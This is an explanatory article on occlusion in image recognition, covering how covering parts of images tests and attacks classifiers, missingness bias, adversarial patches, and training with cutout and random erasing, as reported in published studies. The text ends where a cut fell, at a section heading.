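# Covered, erased and patched images: occlusion, cutout, stripes, text patches and adversarial patches as tests of and attacks on image models

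## What it means to cover part of an image

In computer vision, occlusion means covering part of an image or object so that its pixels no longer show what was there. It happens by accident when a branch hangs in front of a road sign or smoke drifts across a camera's view. Researchers also deliberately black out squares to measure how much of an object a model needs, erase regions of training images so that a model learns to use the rest, and paste in stickers or printed patterns to find out whether an attacker could force a wrong answer. The covering can be a flat colour, a piece of another photograph, a pattern that an algorithm has computed, or a label with words on it.

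A cover hides part of the object and also adds something new to the image, which the model processes like everything else in it. The damage also depends on whether the cover is chosen by chance or by someone who wants the model to fail.

### From pixels to class scores

An image reaches a model as an array of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. An image classifier turns them into one score for each class it has learned, for instance the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores s into probabilities that add up to one:

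p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. It can become wrong because the score of the right class falls or because the score of a wrong class rises above it.

A convolutional network computes its scores using small filters, often three pixels by three, that slide across the whole image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Later layers filter the responses of earlier ones, so their outputs depend on larger and larger areas of the image. Near the end, the network pools the responses from all positions into class scores. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is often used in tests. The filters need a complete grid of numbers, so any pixels removed from an image must be replaced with other values.

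A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, called tiles here, usually of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of them. The model turns each tile into a list of numbers, and every layer then mixes the lists. In the simplified notation of Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, the new list for tile i is a weighted average over all tiles j:

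new x_i = Σ_j α_ij · x_j

A tile in one corner can affect a tile in the opposite corner within a single layer. The attention weights α_ij sum to one, so if the weight on one tile comes close to 1, that tile dominates the sum. Because the model works on a set of tiles, a researcher can also delete some of them and run it on the rest.

CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 family of models, pairs an image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) with a text encoder. Training made the output for each image more similar to the output for its matching caption. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short caption for each class, and CLIP scores the class by how similar the outputs for the caption and the photograph are. A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model along with a question, and the language model writes the answer. Such a model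 combines information from different image regions twice, first in the encoder and again in the language model's layers, which also mix it with the words of the question.

### The covered image as a formula

One line describes every opaque cover:

x' = (1 − M) * x + M * d

Here x is the original image and x' is the covered one. The mask M is a grid of the same height and width, with a 1 at every covered pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The fill d holds the values that go into the covered region, and * means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. One of the two terms is zero at every pixel, so a pixel keeps its original value where M is 0 and takes its value from d where M is 1.

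*KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for cutout and random erasing, two ways of training on partly erased images. The values in d are all zeros for cutout and random numbers for random erasing. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) uses it for adversarial patches, which are bounded regions whose content an algorithm has optimised to make a model give a wrong or chosen output. A zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many researchers first subtract an average colour from every image, and a zero then stands for a middle grey.

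The size of a cover is the share of ones in M. A 50 by 50 pixel square covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 5 percent. In a vision transformer that divides the image into 196 tiles, the same square overlaps 16 to 25 tiles, or 8 to 13 percent, depending on its position. A cover's size also doesn't determine how much of the object it hides, since the same square could cover only a corner of the sky or the whole of a distant bird.

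### What a cover removes and what it adds

A mask over a dog's head in a photograph could be filled with plain black, a photograph of a teapot, an optimised pattern, or a white label with the word "piano" on it. All four fills remove the same evidence about the dog. The teapot also adds evidence for a class the model can recognise. The optimised pattern may look like nothing in particular to a person, but an algorithm has adjusted it until it raises the score for a wrong class. The word adds evidence for "piano" only if the model has learned to connect printed words with their meaning, as CLIP and vision-language models have. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

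If a version of the image existed with the region simply absent, the two effects would separate for any class c:

s_c(x') − s_c(x) = [s_c(absent) − s_c(x)] + [s_c(x') − s_c(absent)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the region, and the second is the effect of the fill. A convolutional network cannot compute the middle quantity, so researchers usually black out the region instead, assuming that black is neutral.

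*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that blacking out part of an image can add evidence as well as remove it. The study removed 16 by 16 pixel blocks from ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting the tiles for a small vision transformer. With half the image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, among them maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph full of black squares somewhat resembles. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant blocks were removed first, which loss of evidence alone would not explain. The vision transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of this contrast. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the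 blocks blacked out reduced the effect considerably, so the evidence that a black square adds depends on the model's training images.

Only a tester can delete tiles. A real sticker reaches a vision transformer as pixels, so what fills the covered area matters there too. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, trained a vision transformer to tell 196 kinds of car apart and covered the test images with either uniform grey or foliage, smoke and rubble cut from photographs. With the same area hidden, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey or smoke did, so the fill must have caused the extra loss. In maps of the regions that drove the output, the visible parts of the car still dominated under grey, but foliage and rubble often drew the emphasis onto the cover itself.

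An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer depends heavily on the second bracket. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tried to make ResNet-50 predict a randomly assigned class. Single-colour rectangles, with colour, position and size chosen by search, succeeded on 25.9 percent of images and covered 18 percent of the picture on average. Patches cut from textures typical of the wanted class succeeded on 99.7 percent and covered 10 percent. The crossword result shows that flat colour does add evidence, though an attacker has little control over it, so Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that flat patches only remove information.

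### From chance to an opponent

In a random occlusion test, chance determines the place and the fill, with no regard to the model. An opponent searches for a cover that works. With f(x') for the model's answer and y for the correct label, the two results are:

average case = mean over images of the probability that f(x') = y, for random M and d

worst case = share of images for which f(x') = y under every permitted M and d

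Accuracy under the worst placement can never exceed average accuracy under random placement, and it can be far lower. A 50 by 50 square fits into a 224 by 224 image at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. Suppose a black square causes an error at 300 of these positions, about 1 percent, in every image. Accuracy is then 99 percent under random placement, but an opponent who can try every position can reduce it to zero. Even after trying 100 random squares per image, a tester would still find no errors in more than a third of the images.

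Patches with a fixed fill can defeat ordinary networks if an attacker searches for where to place them. Yang and colleagues placed three grey rectangles on each image and used a learning algorithm to search for their positions and sizes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.8 percent to zero, with an average of 6.57 percent of the image covered. An older method, which samples 10,000 arrangements per image and keeps the best, reduced accuracy to 0.4 percent but covered 18 percent of the image. Grey rectangles do little harm in most positions, so the damage comes from selecting the arrangement.

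An attacker who controls the fill as well as the position has far more options. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first slide a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the most damaging position, then optimise the pixels inside it. A 50 by 50 square holds 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Consider a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size, and suppose that changing each number moves the score by one unit. Random changes partly cancel, so their total effect is typically about 87 units, the square root of 7,500, while changes that all push in the harmful direction add up to 7,500 units. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the calculation suggests why testing a random fill reveals so little about the effect of the worst one.

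Gu and colleagues measured both ends on the same two models, ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained both models in the same way. Then they changed some of the 196 tiles in images that each model had classified correctly, and counted how many it now got wrong.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random tiles corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
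| All 196 tiles corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 tile optimised | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 tiles optimised | 87.2% | 100% |

The corruptions were of 15 standard types, each at its strongest setting. They leave traces of the original content, so they are milder than a true cover, and the gap in the table somewhat overstates the effect of optimisation. This mildness less easily explains why the vision transformer copes better than the other model with corrupted tiles but worse with optimised ones. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which gives little weight to a corrupted tile but can shift to an optimised one.

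A measured worst-case error rate also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for a harmful patch. Rao and colleagues tested a model trained on images with random patches, which misclassified 9.1 percent of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. They then optimised an 8 by 8 pixel patch at a random place away from the centre. Ten optimisation steps raised the error to 54.7 percent, 100 steps to 93.8 percent and 1,000 steps to 97.5 percent. Stopping at ten steps would have suggested that the model withstood the attack on nearly half the images. Only certified robustness avoids this problem, because it requires a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the output for a given image.

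### Measures of success and the attacker's knowledge

Accuracy is the share of images, covered or not, that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Any wrong answer counts in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack has to produce a chosen one. With a single optimised tile, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images, but only 24.9 percent when they targeted a random class. They counted only images that both of the models they compared had classified correctly before the attack, since a rate over all images would include mistakes that a model makes anyway.

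A white-box attacker can see the model's internals and compute how each pixel of the patch affects the output, while a black-box attacker cannot. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) divides black-box patch attacks into those that build the patch on another model, intending it to work on the target too, and those that query the target repeatedly. Some query attacks, such as the grey-rectangle search, need the model's scores, while others need only its final answer.

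### Patches and small perturbations

Much of the research on adversarial images is about changes that spread over the whole picture and are too faint for people to notice. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image and keeps its size within a limit ε, for instance at most 8 steps out of 255 for any pixel value. A patch, by contrast, may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region, and it is usually in plain view.

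Here too, random changes do far less harm than changes optimised to fool the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For images that it classified correctly, its answer stayed the same under 97.64 percent of small random changes on average. Optimised changes reduced its accuracy to zero. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives that, when noise covers the whole image, random noise must be larger than worst-case noise to change the answer, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that factor would be about 390.

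Protection against faint perturbations does not carry over to patches. Yang and colleagues attacked a network designed and trained to withstand such perturbations, which had 61.6 percent accuracy on clean images. A white-box perturbation attack of 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 45.5 percent, while coloured rectangles covering on average 0.48 percent of the image reduced it to zero. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in face recognition, where the accuracy of their best model trained against perturbations fell below 40 percent when an attacker optimised the pixels inside a pair of eyeglass frames. Their models were much more accurate under the faint perturbations they had trained on, which suggests that the training worked but did not prepare them for the eyeglass attack.

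## How accuracy falls as more of an image is covered

Testers can measure the effect of random occlusion by covering a randomly placed share of every image, recording the model's accuracy, and repeating the test with larger shares. The resulting curve of average-case accuracy starts at the accuracy on whole images and ends at the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.1 percent for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, when the images are fully covered. A curve that stays high suggests that the model can recognise an object from whatever parts remain visible. A steep fall is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost parts it needed or the cover may have misled it.

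### How testers cover images

To make an occlusion map, a tester slides one grey square across a single image and records, at each position u, how far the probability of the correct class falls:

map(u) = p_y(x) − p_y(x'_u)

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made the method well known in 2014. High values mark the regions the output depends on. Moving a 50 by 50 pixel square across a 224 by 224 pixel image, 8 pixels at a time, takes 22 × 22 = 484 runs of the model.

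Covering one square at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a model can recognise a cat from either eye, covering one eye changes little, and neither eye stands out on the map. RISE reduces this problem by covering many places at once. It runs the model on thousands of copies of the image with different random masks, then gives each pixel the average score from the copies that left it visible. Lee, Bargal and colleagues used 14,000 masks per image in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023).

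Tile dropping measures accuracy across the full range of coverage. The tester divides each image into a grid and blacks out randomly chosen squares, gradually increasing their number. The test is easy to run and the tester knows exactly how much of the image is covered, but real objects are rarely hidden by scattered black squares.

Other designs cover part of the image with solid objects. Lee and colleagues pasted cut-outs of things like popcorn, drones and bacteria onto ImageNet photographs. None of these is an ImageNet class, so the cut-out doesn't give the model a second correct answer. They also photographed more than 40 household objects on a table while moving a painted block or card past each one in 12 steps. Rendered scenes allow finer control, since the software can produce the same scene with and without the occluder.

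### Tile dropping in 2021

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 14 by 14 grid and set a growing number of the squares to zero. They called this dropping, although the model still received the black squares as input. With half of the squares zeroed at random, DeiT-small classified 70 percent of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing. The two models are about the same size, with 22 and 23 million parameters. The larger DeiT-base still classified 37 percent correctly with 90 percent of the squares zeroed.

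In two further conditions, Naseer and colleagues chose which tiles to drop by salience instead of at random. They ranked the tiles using the attention weights of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels whose attention tends to fall on foreground objects, and dropped either the tiles with the most attention or those with the least. The transformers again did much better than ResNet-50.

The salience results aren't directly comparable with the random ones, because the amount dropped is measured as a share of DINO's attention, not of image area. Half of the attention may fall on a tenth of the pixels. DeiT-base scored 81.7 percent on whole images and 75.5 percent with half of the tiles dropped at random. In the two salience conditions, with the amount dropped set at 50 percent, it scored 68.1 and 71.3 percent, but the paper's labels don't make clear which score is for the foreground.

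ResNet-50's collapse also appeared in its internal features. Naseer and colleagues dropped half of the tiles from images and correlated each model's final features before and after. The correlation was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-base.

In another experiment, they shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 frame, so that black filled about 67 percent of the input but hid none of the photograph. DeiT-small classified 62.9 percent of these images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 5.4 percent. Shrinking removes some detail, and ResNet-50 may be poor at recognizing small objects, but a score this low suggests that black areas cause much of the drop in accuracy even when they hide nothing.

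### Newer convolutional networks

The 2021 comparison set new transformers against a convolutional design from the mid-2010s. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network introduced in 2022, takes much of its design and training procedure from transformers. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compares ConvNeXt with Swin, a vision transformer that starts from tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention within local windows. The paper uses five pairs of models, matched in size and close in ImageNet accuracy.

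When the tile-dropping test was repeated with ConvNeXt, the network kept a large part of its accuracy even with more than 50 percent of the image covered. The older convolutional networks had lost half of their accuracy with about 10 percent covered and nearly all of it by 40 percent. Swin was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt up to 50 percent coverage and far more accurate beyond that.

Ruiz and colleagues then built a virtual kitchen with 92 models of everyday objects and 27 kinds of lighting. A stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block moved from left to right between the camera and the object. Both networks had learned from real photographs, and either might cope badly with rendered ones for reasons unrelated to occlusion. The study therefore counted only objects that a model recognised before the occluder appeared:

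retained(u) = images correct without the occluder and with it at position u / images correct without it

A prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five highest scores. Accuracy fell substantially for both kinds of network as the occluder moved in front of the object. Swin kept more of its accuracy where the overlap was greatest, and slightly more at many other positions. Ruiz and colleagues concluded that Swin was only slightly more robust to occlusion.

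Even this small advantage depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues later reported plain top-five accuracy on the same occlusion scenes, and the smallest ConvNeXt scored 25.4 percent against 18.4 percent for the smallest Swin. ConvNeXt recognised more of the partly hidden objects, but Swin kept a larger share of those it could recognise to begin with. Plain accuracy matters more when choosing a model, while the retained share better measures the effect of occlusion.

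### Real occluders and human observers

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) took their test images from videos of partly hidden objects. Their benchmark, IRUO, contains about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object at three levels of occlusion: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. They further trained ImageNet models on the unoccluded images only.

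Accuracy fell far less under real occlusion than in the 2021 results. The best model was Swin trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images. Its accuracy fell from 89.4 percent to 76.0 and then 59.7 percent across the three levels, while ResNet-50 fell from 79.3 to 65.1 and then 46.8 percent. Swin lost 29.7 points in total and ResNet-50 lost 32.5, so most of Swin's lead under occlusion was already present on unoccluded images. CompositionalNet, a model designed for hidden objects, came last at every level. Kassaw and colleagues concluded that none of the models had an advantage specific to occlusion, and that improving ordinary accuracy would also improve accuracy on hidden objects.

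They also asked 20 people to classify 200 images each from a subset of 552, and excluded two people whose scores were unusually low. When up to half of the object was hidden, people scored 86.2 percent and Swin with Mixup scored 83.7 percent. When more than half was hidden, the scores were 80.0 and 77.2 percent. Each level had only 184 images, so the model's score alone has a standard error of about 3 points, and the test is too small to establish gaps of this size. The gap was wider for covers made of thin lines or tiny squares, which belong with repeated patterns.

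Artificial covers are much easier to produce than real ones, so Kassaw and colleagues also tested whether models rank in the same order under both. They covered the unoccluded images with plain boxes, noise, a zebra texture or cut-out objects. The table gives accuracy for five of the models, none trained with Mixup. All columns after the first are for objects more than half hidden.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Real occluder | Black box | Zebra texture | Pasted object |
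|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 89.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.1% | 48.0% |

A statistical test found that the rankings agreed more than would be expected by chance, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. Kassaw and colleagues concluded that artificial covers are a reasonable substitute for real ones for comparing models. But rankings can agree more than chance and still differ on particular models. ViT-B, an early vision transformer, slightly outperformed ResNet-50 behind real occluders but scored less than half as much as ResNet-50 behind black boxes. DeiT-B was far ahead of ResNet-50 in most conditions but behind it under the zebra texture. A tester who used only one type of artificial cover could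 easily pick the wrong model.

The absolute scores are even less comparable. Most models did better with a black box than with a real occluder, but the images with real occluders come from different video frames, which may be harder for other reasons.

### Why transformers do better

In the main 2021 test, the black squares lined up exactly with the transformers' tiles. With half of the squares covered, 98 of the 196 tiles remained intact and the rest were entirely black, which probably made it easy for the attention layers to give them little weight. If the mask were shifted by half a tile both horizontally and vertically, a typical tile would overlap four squares of the mask's grid, and only about one tile in 16 would remain fully visible.

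Naseer and colleagues tested this objection by shifting the masks, changing the size of the squares and blacking out single pixels at random. The transformers did better when the squares matched whole tiles, and the accuracy of the largest one, ViT-L, dropped markedly with shifted masks. But the transformers generally kept their lead over ResNet-50, even when single pixels were blacked out, which leaves hardly any tile intact. The match with the grid therefore explains only part of their advantage.

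Training is a more serious confounder. The 2021 DeiT models were trained with extensive data augmentation, while ResNet-50 was not. The standard training scripts for ConvNeXt and Swin also include random erasing, so both networks had been trained on partly overwritten images before anyone tested them on tile dropping. ConvNeXt's resistance could come from its newer design, its training or both.

The IRUO results suggest that training can greatly affect accuracy on covered objects. DeiT-B and ViT-B have almost the same architecture and differ mainly in their training. When black boxes hid more than half of the object, DeiT-B's accuracy was 74.8 percent and ViT-B's was 25.8 percent.

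There is also evidence that architecture matters. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with the same augmentation, only random crops and flips. The transformer's predictions still changed much less often as blocks were removed, whether the researchers blacked out the pixels or deleted the tiles, although deletion worked better. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models without augmentation on images whose natural textures they had replaced with painted styles. These models also withstood tile dropping better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of images.

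Attention probably explains why transformers handle covered images better than convolutional networks with equal training. In attention maps averaged over the whole validation set, the later layers of DeiT-base concentrated on the uncovered parts of the image. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't reduce the influence of a region that doesn't fit the rest of the image. But the comparisons also suggest that changing the training can make a larger difference than changing the architecture.

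Lee and colleagues tried to give convolutional networks the same selectivity through training. Their method, Patch Mixing, replaces randomly chosen squares of one training image, A, with the corresponding squares of another, B. If r is the share of squares replaced, the label becomes:

y' = (1 − r) · y_A + r · y_B

The procedure divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid and replaces some of the squares with squares from another image. If 30 percent of the squares in a photograph of a dog come from a photograph of a teapot, the label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 teapot. Training alternates at random between this procedure, Mixup and CutMix, which pastes in a single rectangle from another image. It leaves out random erasing, because combining that with the grid procedure removed too much information and lowered accuracy.

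Before this training, ConvNeXt lost accuracy much faster than Swin as squares from other photographs replaced parts of the test images. Afterwards it matched Swin. Swin gained little from the same training. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that transformers already have the ability that the training gave ConvNeXt.

Patch Mixing helped only slightly with other kinds of cover. On photographs with pasted cut-outs, it raised the smallest ConvNeXt's average accuracy across 10, 20 and 30 percent coverage from 47.6 to 48.9 percent. A Swin of the same size scored 56.5 percent without Patch Mixing, so the training closed about a seventh of the gap. For the next size up, the gap shrank only from 11.0 to 10.3 points. On the photographs of household objects, the smallest ConvNeXt gained 2.2 points, or about 11 of the roughly 500 occluded images, and the larger one gained nothing.

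Lee and colleagues also used a variant of RISE to measure how much importance each model gave to the foreign squares. For the smallest ConvNeXt, this fell as expected but only very slightly, from 0.0201 to 0.0194, compared with 0.0196 for Swin. ConvNeXt appears to have learned to handle the particular disturbance in its training images, which is a narrower ability than the general selectivity claimed in the paper's title.

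More recent work also suggests that the gap in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers has narrowed. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026), horizontal lines hid about a quarter of each of 80 objects. Transformers were far more robust than ResNet, but ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers. All of these comparisons use models trained to recognise objects in images. A vision-language model can also use the question and its knowledge of what tends to appear together, so its accuracy could fall quite differently as more of the image is covered.

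### The choice of fill

Ordinary training photographs contain almost nothing like a black square, so covering part of an image with one can distort a model's predictions. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They found that black squares push ResNet-50 towards classes such as crossword puzzle, which casts doubt on tile dropping as a measure of lost information. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, ResNet-50's changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class.

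Jain and colleagues tried replacing black with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, but ResNet-50 behaved much as before. Blurring the region reduced the bias but left information behind, since a person can still roughly tell what a fully blurred photograph shows. It tends to be hard to remove all the information from a region without making it look strange.

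The arrangement of the cover also matters. The bias in ResNet-50 was smaller when the squares were very large. This may partly explain why ResNet-50 scored 54.0 percent on IRUO images covered by solid black boxes but only 0.1 percent on ImageNet images covered by scattered squares. The tasks also differ, since IRUO has 23 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

Missingness bias also affects the maps that researchers use to explain individual predictions. Jain and colleagues examined LIME, a common method that covers random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores:

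score ≈ w_0 + Σ_j w_j · v_j

Here v_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if a fill covers it, and the weight w_j is the region's importance. The weights were computed from 1,000 covered versions of each image, and the process was repeated with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the highest-weighted regions agreed across colours barely more than random selections would.

Covering the supposedly important regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as covering random ones. After the network was trained further on images with half of the blocks blacked out, covering the regions that its own map ranked highest changed its predictions faster than covering random ones. An occlusion map of an ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore partly reflect the fill colour, and comparing maps made with several fills is a simple check.

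Covering part of an image can also mislead a transformer if the covered area is passed to it as pixels. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour remained visible. Across scans, the model's answers still shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided covering the central area, where tumours were most likely to be.

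They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without the cover:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies on covered images ‖ class frequencies on whole images)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows as they become more different. A low value doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model that assigned classes at random but in the right proportions would also score zero.

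Sridhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and corrected only its output scores z:

z' = W·z + b

They chose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected answer for a covered image would match the model's answer for the whole image. This reduced the bias. On the brain scans it also raised accuracy at every level of coverage, so the method did more than restore the right proportions. Separate corrections for different levels of coverage worked better than a single one. They infer that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output scores, in which case removing it would take much less computation than retraining the model.

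The correction suits a tester, who knows what the fill is and can prepare examples with it. It helps less with an unfamiliar object in front of a camera, since the examples used to fit the correction may not resemble that object. It can also overfit when there are many classes, because W has one entry for every pair of classes, or a million entries for ImageNet.

The colour of the fill can also make an ordinary test underestimate a model's accuracy. King and colleagues coloured their lines to blend in with either the object or the background. Standard convolutional networks did significantly better with these lines than with black ones, although camouflage might be expected to make recognition harder. Transformers and newer convolutional networks performed about equally with both. With the same share of the object hidden, black lines therefore overstated both the difficulty for standard convolutional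 networks and the gap between them and transformers.

### Masking unknown occluders

Gijzen and colleagues found that foliage and rubble lower a car classifier's accuracy more than plain grey does. Their 2026 method, OASIC, therefore finds the occluder and paints it grey before classifying the image.

An anomaly detector compares the image with features from clean photographs of cars and gives each pixel a likelihood of being covered. A threshold set separately for each image divides the pixels into covered and visible ones, and the method fills the covered ones with mid-grey. It also estimates how severe the occlusion is from the average likelihood over the whole image, and uses this estimate to choose among several classifiers. The classifiers were trained on cars with random grey covers, each up to a different maximum share, with the maximums 10 percentage points apart. Gijzen and colleagues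 found that no single classifier was best throughout, and that each worked best on images covered to about its own maximum.

Measured by the area under the accuracy curve, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained only on clean cars and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars behind vegetation. Grey masking doesn't restore any hidden part of a car, so it must help by removing a distraction. Choosing a classifier by the severity of the occlusion also helped, and combining the two steps worked better than either alone.

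The evidence comes from one set of car photographs, partly covered by computer-generated shapes filled with cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble. The detector also does worst on the most heavily covered images. With a fifth of the image behind rubble, it had a 94.4 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen covered pixel as more suspicious than a visible one. With four fifths covered, the chance fell to 58.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

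## Training on images with erased regions

Covering parts of the training images is a common way to prepare a model to recognise partly hidden objects. Ordinary training photographs include few examples of these, because photographers tend to place the subject in the middle and in full view. A network trained on them can learn to recognise a cat by its face and ignore the rest. If some training images lack the face but keep the label "cat", the network has to use the body as well.

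Erasing is also a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images so that a network cannot simply memorise them. Most studies therefore measure its effect on uncovered test images. Most later methods build on two that appeared in 2017.

### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, erase one square from every training image:

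1. Subtract the average colour from all images, so that zero stands for that colour.
2. Each time an image comes up in training, pick one of its pixels at random.
3. Set a square of fixed size around that pixel to zero, ignoring any part that falls outside the image.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

The share of the image covered varies because the square can extend past the border. A 16 by 16 square covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or 25 percent, when it lies wholly inside, but only 28 percent of the possible centres place it there. Averaged over all centres, the part inside the image is 14 pixels wide and 14 pixels high, so the square covers a mean of 196 pixels, or about 19 percent. A square centred in a corner can cover as few as 64 pixels, or 6 percent.

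DeVries and Taylor found that letting the erased square extend past the image's edge was critical to good results. They suggest that a network needs some training images in which most of the picture is visible. Keeping the square entirely inside the image but erasing it in only half of the images worked about as well.

The table gives error rates on uncovered test images for models trained without and with cutout. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Training for the CIFAR models also included random flips and crops. Shake-Shake is a network that adds random noise to its internal signals during training.

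| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.72% → 3.99% | 22.46% → 21.96% | – |
| Wide ResNet | 3.87% → 3.08% | 18.8% → 18.41% | 1.60% → 1.30% |
| Shake-Shake | 2.86% → 2.56% | 15.85% → 15.20% | – |

Cutout reduced the Wide ResNet's errors by about a fifth on CIFAR-10 but by only 2 percent on CIFAR-100. The gains were larger without flips and crops. On CIFAR-100, for instance, error fell from 26.06 to 23.94 percent. Cutout's benefits therefore partly overlap with those of these older methods.

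As the erased square grew, accuracy rose to a peak, then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without cutout. The best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor attribute the difference to the finer classes of CIFAR-100, which include five kinds of tree. Telling a maple from an oak depends on small details, and the surroundings offer little help when a square hides those details.

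### Random erasing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, vary the size and shape of the cover and leave some images whole. With their usual settings for classification, the procedure is:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image unchanged and stop.
2. Otherwise draw an area S between 2 and 40 percent of the image, and a ratio r of height to width between 0.3 and 3.33.
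3. Compute the height √(S · r) and the width √(S / r).
4. Draw a random point for the upper left corner. If the rectangle does not fit inside the image, return to step 2.
5. Give every pixel in the rectangle its own random value from 0 to 255.

Suppose the first draw for a 32 by 32 image gives an area of 20 percent, or 204.8 pixels, and a ratio of 2. The rectangle is then about 20 pixels high and 10 wide. If its left edge falls at pixel 25, it would reach pixel 35, so the procedure rejects it and draws again. A second draw of 10 percent and a ratio of 0.5 gives a rectangle about 7 pixels high and 14 wide. If its top-left corner is 10 pixels from the left and 20 from the top, it ends at pixel 24 across and 27 down, so it fits. The procedure fills these 98 pixels with noise.

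The retry rule makes small rectangles more common than large ones. A square with 40 percent of the image's area fits on about 14 percent of attempts, and a square with 2 percent fits on about 74 percent. If all the rectangles were square, the average erased area would be about 16 percent of the image, below the permitted range's midpoint of 21 percent.

On CIFAR-10, adding random erasing to flips and crops lowered the error of a ResNet-18 variant from 5.17 to 4.31 percent. Used alone, random erasing was by far the weakest of the three methods. It reduced the error from 11.31 to 10.13 percent, while flips reduced it to 8.30 and crops to 6.33. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, therefore recommend adding random erasing to the older methods rather than replacing them with it.

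Random erasing's advantage may also depend on the training setup. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested both 2017 methods on a ResNet-18 in *GridMask Data Augmentation*. Random erasing raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.28 to 95.32 percent, while cutout raised it to 96.25. They trained for longer than the original studies and used a slightly different network from Zhong and colleagues, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which method is better.

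### The fill and the shape of the gap

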